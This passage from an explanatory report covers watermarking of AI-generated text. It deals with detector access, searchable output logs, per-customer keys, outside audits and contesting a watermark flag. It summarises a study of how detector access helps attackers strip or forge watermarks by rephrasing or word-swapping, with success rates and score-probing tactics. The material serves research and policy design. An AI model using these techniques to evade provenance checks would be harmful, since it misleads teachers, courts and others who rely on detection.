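Competition law limits what rival companies may agree on, so a common scheme could raise legal questions. An agreement on how detectors exchange results seems fairly safe, because the companies would still compete on their models and watermarks. An agreement never to sell unmarked text would be more doubtful, since it would stop providers from competing for the customers who want unmarked text.

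EU law already requires the mark, so such an agreement would add little there. In the United States, where no federal law requires one, the agreement would do what the two providers in the earlier example could not do by themselves. This makes it attractive as a safety measure, but a competition authority might examine it for the same reason.

A shared service could also disadvantage small companies if the large ones kept them out. The Code requires a consortium to let any signatory, including a small one, join its detection service. Even an open service would collect sensitive information, because its results would show roughly how much of the submitted text came from each provider. An independent operator could keep those estimates from the competing companies.

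### Keeping searchable records instead

Providers could also keep a searchable database of their models' output, which Aaronson rejected. It works for short answers and computer code, where watermarks are weak, and it doesn't affect the model's choice of words. It would also help to expose forgeries. Puccetti considers such a database useful when paraphrasing has removed a watermark, since a search can look for similar passages as well as identical ones.

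Storage would be manageable for a large company. A provider that wrote a billion 2,000-character answers a day would add about two terabytes of text daily, plus the index needed to search it. Puccetti notes that suitable search tools already exist.

Searching for similar text brings back the problem of repeated tests, because every stored answer is another chance for a false match. This provider would have about 365 billion answers after a year. Even if each had only a one in 100 billion chance of falsely matching a given human-written essay, the essay would match three or four of them on average. The provider would have to count only very similar text as a match, which would make paraphrases harder to find.

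The greater drawback of a searchable log is the risk to privacy. People ask chatbots about illnesses, divorces and legal trouble, and the answers often reveal the questions. A log creates a new record of these conversations that thieves could steal and authorities could demand, whereas a watermark does not. If providers pooled their logs, one breach could expose the users of every service.

Under the Code, logging is not enough by itself. Signatories that keep logs for this purpose may store only the output, must protect journalists' sources, and must give users control over what is kept and for how long. These protections are sensible, but user control also lets a student who plans to cheat turn logging off.

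The shared service could limit log searches by asking each provider to check for its watermark first and to search its logs only if its detector found one. The search would clear most of the honest writers whom any of ten detectors had flagged by chance, because their essays would not be in the logs. A student who had asked the model to proofread an essay would still be flagged, because the logs would contain the full corrected version.

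## Who may run the detector, and who checks the providers' claims

If anyone could run the detectors, a teacher could check an essay in seconds, but a student could also keep rewording it before submission until the result was negative. A forger could adjust a text that Claude never wrote until the detector attributed it to Claude. Keeping detectors private prevents students and forgers from testing their changes this way, but it also leaves most readers unable to check anything.

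### Who has access now

OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations to use its text detector and decides them case by case, according to Rijo. OpenAI said it kept the detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Its checker for images and audio is open to anyone, and developers can build it into their own software.

In August, Anthropic said it would "soon" offer a detection service. It now runs one as a private preview for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access but gives no date. A university can therefore apply, but a private tutor or a novelist accused of using Claude probably can't.

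There are conflicting accounts of how open Google's text detector is, probably because Google has published its detection code but not its key. Anyone can run the code on text they marked with their own key, but checking Gemini's text requires Google's key. Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September that no public tool could test the watermarks that Google and Anthropic actually use. Google's detector therefore also appears to be closed to most teachers.

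The Code of Practice allows restrictions like these for now by letting signatories limit the detection of chat text to vetted users. According to the law firm Freshfields, signatories must host the detector in the EU or let people run it locally. The firm adds that the detector must be free unless the provider has fewer than a million monthly users and substantial running costs. Anthropic says its list of eligible groups follows its commitments under the Code. OpenAI's wording is vaguer, so the company decides whether a school or a local newspaper counts as an expert organisation.

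Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule* that Aaronson was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public still has no effective detection tools.

### What an open detector would give away

Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much a detector helps an attacker. They had an open-weight model write watermarked answers of about 360 tokens each to 1,000 questions, and set the detector's false positive rate at 1 in 1,000. They tried to remove the watermark either by rephrasing each answer with a smaller model or by replacing a tenth of its words. They tried to forge it by making similar changes to human-written answers. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against Aaronson's method with a single key.

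| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no answer | Score for every token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Remove by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Remove by replacing words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forge by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forge by replacing words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

A detector that scores every token is too dangerous to publish because it shows an attacker which words to change. A detector that gives only an overall score is almost as dangerous, since an attacker can replace one word at a time and see how the score changes.

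A yes-or-no answer from the detector barely helps a forger. It helps someone removing the mark mainly because they can see when to stop, and so change the text less. Each attempt takes a query, so the company could limit the number of queries. Milis and colleagues also suggest answering at random when a score is close to the threshold, but they haven't tested this.

The rise from 70 to 81 per cent understates how much access to a detector would help a student who cheats. Without a detector, about 30 per cent of the rephrased answers still had a detectable mark, and a student could not have known which ones. Students who could run the detector would find out whether the mark remained before handing the essay in, and could write it themselves if it did. The detector would then catch hardly any of the students who checked first, though Mowshowitz's experience with Pangram suggests that few would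 check.

Keeping the detector private does not prevent forgery either, because an attacker can learn the pattern from a large collection of marked text. In the same study, such attacks forged most texts when the watermark used two preceding tokens, but at most 3 per cent when it used three. SynthID-Text and textGrain use four preceding tokens.

### Letting anyone verify the mark

In principle, a digital signature would let anyone check a text for a watermark without helping them forge one. The provider would sign the text with a private key and hide the signature in the choice of words. Anyone could then check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create new signatures.

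It is hard to fit a signature into text that people edit. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, so it would need 512 tokens if each token could hide one bit. Milis and colleagues say that existing schemes for doing this either work only if a continuous stretch of text survives editing or are impractical for predictable writing.

A company could instead publish the key to an ordinary watermark. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) points out that the public would no longer have to trust the company to report results honestly. But outsiders could also use the key to put the company's watermark on their own text.

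Milis and colleagues propose a compromise with two keys. The software picks one of them at random for each token. The company publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other key private.

Using two keys makes the watermark somewhat harder to detect. In a 400-token passage with an even choice between two words at every token, unmarked text scores 400 on average under Aaronson's scoring. Text marked with a single key averages 600, which is ten standard deviations higher. With two keys, marked text averages only 500 on the public detector, or five standard deviations above unmarked text. The company can combine both keys' scores, which raises the gap to about seven standard deviations.

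In return, the company can detect some tampering. A forger who sees only the public score might raise it from 400 to 500 while the private score stays near 400. In genuine marked text, the two scores typically differ by about 30, so a gap of 100 is suspicious. Someone who uses the public detector to remove the mark would tend to leave the public score below the private one.

A careful attacker can keep the gap small. When the researchers let such an attacker see token scores and replace up to a fifth of the words, the forgeries fooled the public detector almost every time. In the most successful version, about 45 per cent also passed both of the company's private tests. Milis and colleagues describe the added risk as "real but bounded", but a 45 per cent success rate still seems too high if a university or court treats the mark as evidence against somebody.

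A service that gives only yes-or-no answers looks safer for now, since forgeries succeeded at most about 1 per cent of the time against such detectors in the study. Publishing a key would let social networks and schools build the detector into their own software, and nobody would have to send a student's essay to an AI company. However, only the company could test for tampering, so a teacher using the public detector might still believe a forgery.

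In TextSeal2, Sander and colleagues combine the two keys without weakening the company's own test. They suggest that a company could give each outside organisation a separate key, but every extra key would weaken each organisation's test.

### Whether a watermark could identify the user

The published version of SynthID-Text carries no information about users, but a company could add some by hiding a short message in the text, such as an account number. It could also identify customers without a hidden message by giving each one a separate key and checking which key matches the text.

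Even a company with a million customers, each assigned a separate key, could identify which customer generated a text if it had enough of that text. To keep the total false positive rate at 1 per cent, it would need a rate of 1 in 100 million for each key. In 200-token passages with an even choice at every token, it could still identify the right customer about three quarters of the time. If only one token in five offered such a choice, it would almost never succeed with 1,000 tokens but nearly always with 10,000. An investigator with a list of 50 suspects would need much less text.

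The company can usually identify users more easily from its records, which show who received which answer. Separate keys would matter most if the company had deleted those records or promised not to keep them.

Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor its key reveals anything about users. Rijo reports a narrower assurance from OpenAI, that the detector does not identify the user or reveal prompts or conversations. This leaves open how OpenAI assigns its keys.

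Nemecek and colleagues argue that no outside test could distinguish one shared key from a separate key for each customer. This claim seems too strong for SynthID-Text. In the weather example, after the same words, "grey" had a probability of 0.84 under one key and 0.36 under another. Someone with two accounts could request the same sentence many times from each, and a large difference in the results would suggest that the accounts had different keys.

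But if there were no difference, the test would show only that those two accounts probably shared a key at the time. The company could still use separate keys for a few people it wanted to trace. Outsiders therefore could not confirm the company's denial, though they might be able to show that it was false.

An auditor inside the company could find out how many keys exist, who holds them, how often they change and whether the choice of key depends on the customer. The auditor would need to inspect both the list of keys and the software that generates customers' text, and to return regularly because the company could change either.

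### What outsiders cannot check

Nemecek and colleagues consider this inability to verify companies' claims the main governance failure, more serious than any fault in the watermarks. They sort the claims in the August dispute by what it would take to settle each one. Outsiders can already check whether Claude's text contains hidden characters, and Anthropic's statement that it doesn't has held up. Outsiders would need Anthropic's help to find out whether the watermark harms Claude's writing, because nobody else can switch it off. An independent auditor would have to check how the keys are used.

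It is also unclear whether companies deliberately switch their watermarks off where the model has little choice of next word. Anthropic says it does not apply the watermark where an exact word is required, such as after "2 + 2 =". This could mean that Anthropic switches the watermark off there, or just that the key has no effect when there is only one suitable word. If Anthropic does switch it off, a lot of computer code may have no watermark, and nobody outside the company would know how much.

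Nemecek and colleagues set out five requirements. Each company could meet the first two on its own, but the other three need outside bodies or cooperation between companies.

| Requirement | What it would help to settle | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release matched outputs with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports scores | Effects on quality, and how often the detector flags human writing that a model edited | OpenAI has published some detection rates, but its detector does not report scores |
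| Disclose the watermark's settings | Where the mark is weak or absent | Anthropic lists its marked models and the sampling changes that make some marks unreliable |
| Allow accredited audits of keys and detectors | Whether keys identify customers, and whether advertised error rates are right | In September, no body existed to conduct or accredit them |
| Agree on a shared way to test watermarks | How companies' results compare, including across languages | The Code encourages common tests |
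| Agree on a common way to query detectors | Whether text has passed through several companies' models | Signatories must make detection interoperable by February 2027 |

The first requirement conflicts with the findings of Milis and colleagues, because public scores would help attackers. One solution, which Nemecek and colleagues also mention, is to give scores only to accredited researchers and auditors.

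Since September, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral have published accounts of their watermarks, and OpenAI has said it will add more detail and make its technology open source. These releases let outsiders study the methods, but they do not show whether a company has set up its system as described.

Anthropic's decision to give independent researchers access to its detector could be more useful. The researchers could measure how often it flags human writing that Claude has edited, if Anthropic's terms let them report the results.

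Nemecek and colleagues also blame the lack of verification for the anger at Anthropic in August. This explains only part of it, because many of Claude's customers were worried that a client or employer would discover that they used AI, and an audited, more reliable detector would have made discovery more likely.

### How to contest a result

Someone accused on the basis of a watermark might argue that the detector is wrong, or that the mark is genuine but does not show what the accuser thinks it shows. Anthropic's guidance supports the second argument by describing a detected mark as "not fully conclusive". CEPA warns that employers, publishers and recruiters could still treat a mark as proof that someone did not do their own work.

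The best evidence of how someone used Claude is often the conversation. A student who wrote an essay in Polish could show the original text and the request to translate it. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) notes that even text Claude has only proofread carries its mark. But light corrections rarely lead to a flag, so a student who is flagged after asking only for proofreading should check whether Claude made larger changes.

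People who never used a model have difficulty proving it. They can offer drafts, notes and a document's editing history. They also need to ask which company's detector the accuser used, how long the passage was, what the detector's false positive rate was and what kind of writing the company used to measure that rate. A flag on 150 words of legal writing is much weaker evidence than one on a 3,000-word essay, especially if the company set its threshold using ordinary web pages.

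They should also ask for a record of the result. The law firm PLMJ says the Code allows users to export results with a digital signature, a timestamp and a hash. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, so the student could use it to confirm that the university tested the essay exactly as they submitted it.

Getting a second opinion is harder. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists accused people among those who can use its detector, and rerunning the same test would only give the same score. Nemecek and colleagues object that the company sets the threshold, controls access and settles disputes. They want a way to contest results that doesn't depend on the company alone.

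If a detector flags a student's essay, an accredited laboratory with access to the detector's scores could check the result by testing 1,000 essays that students on the same course wrote before ChatGPT existed. If 20 of them scored as high as the disputed essay, the flag would be weak evidence. If none did, a chance match would be unlikely, although the laboratory would still have to consider whether someone had forged the watermark. A university with access to a detector could run a simpler check now, before accusing any current students, by counting how many of its old essays the detector flags.
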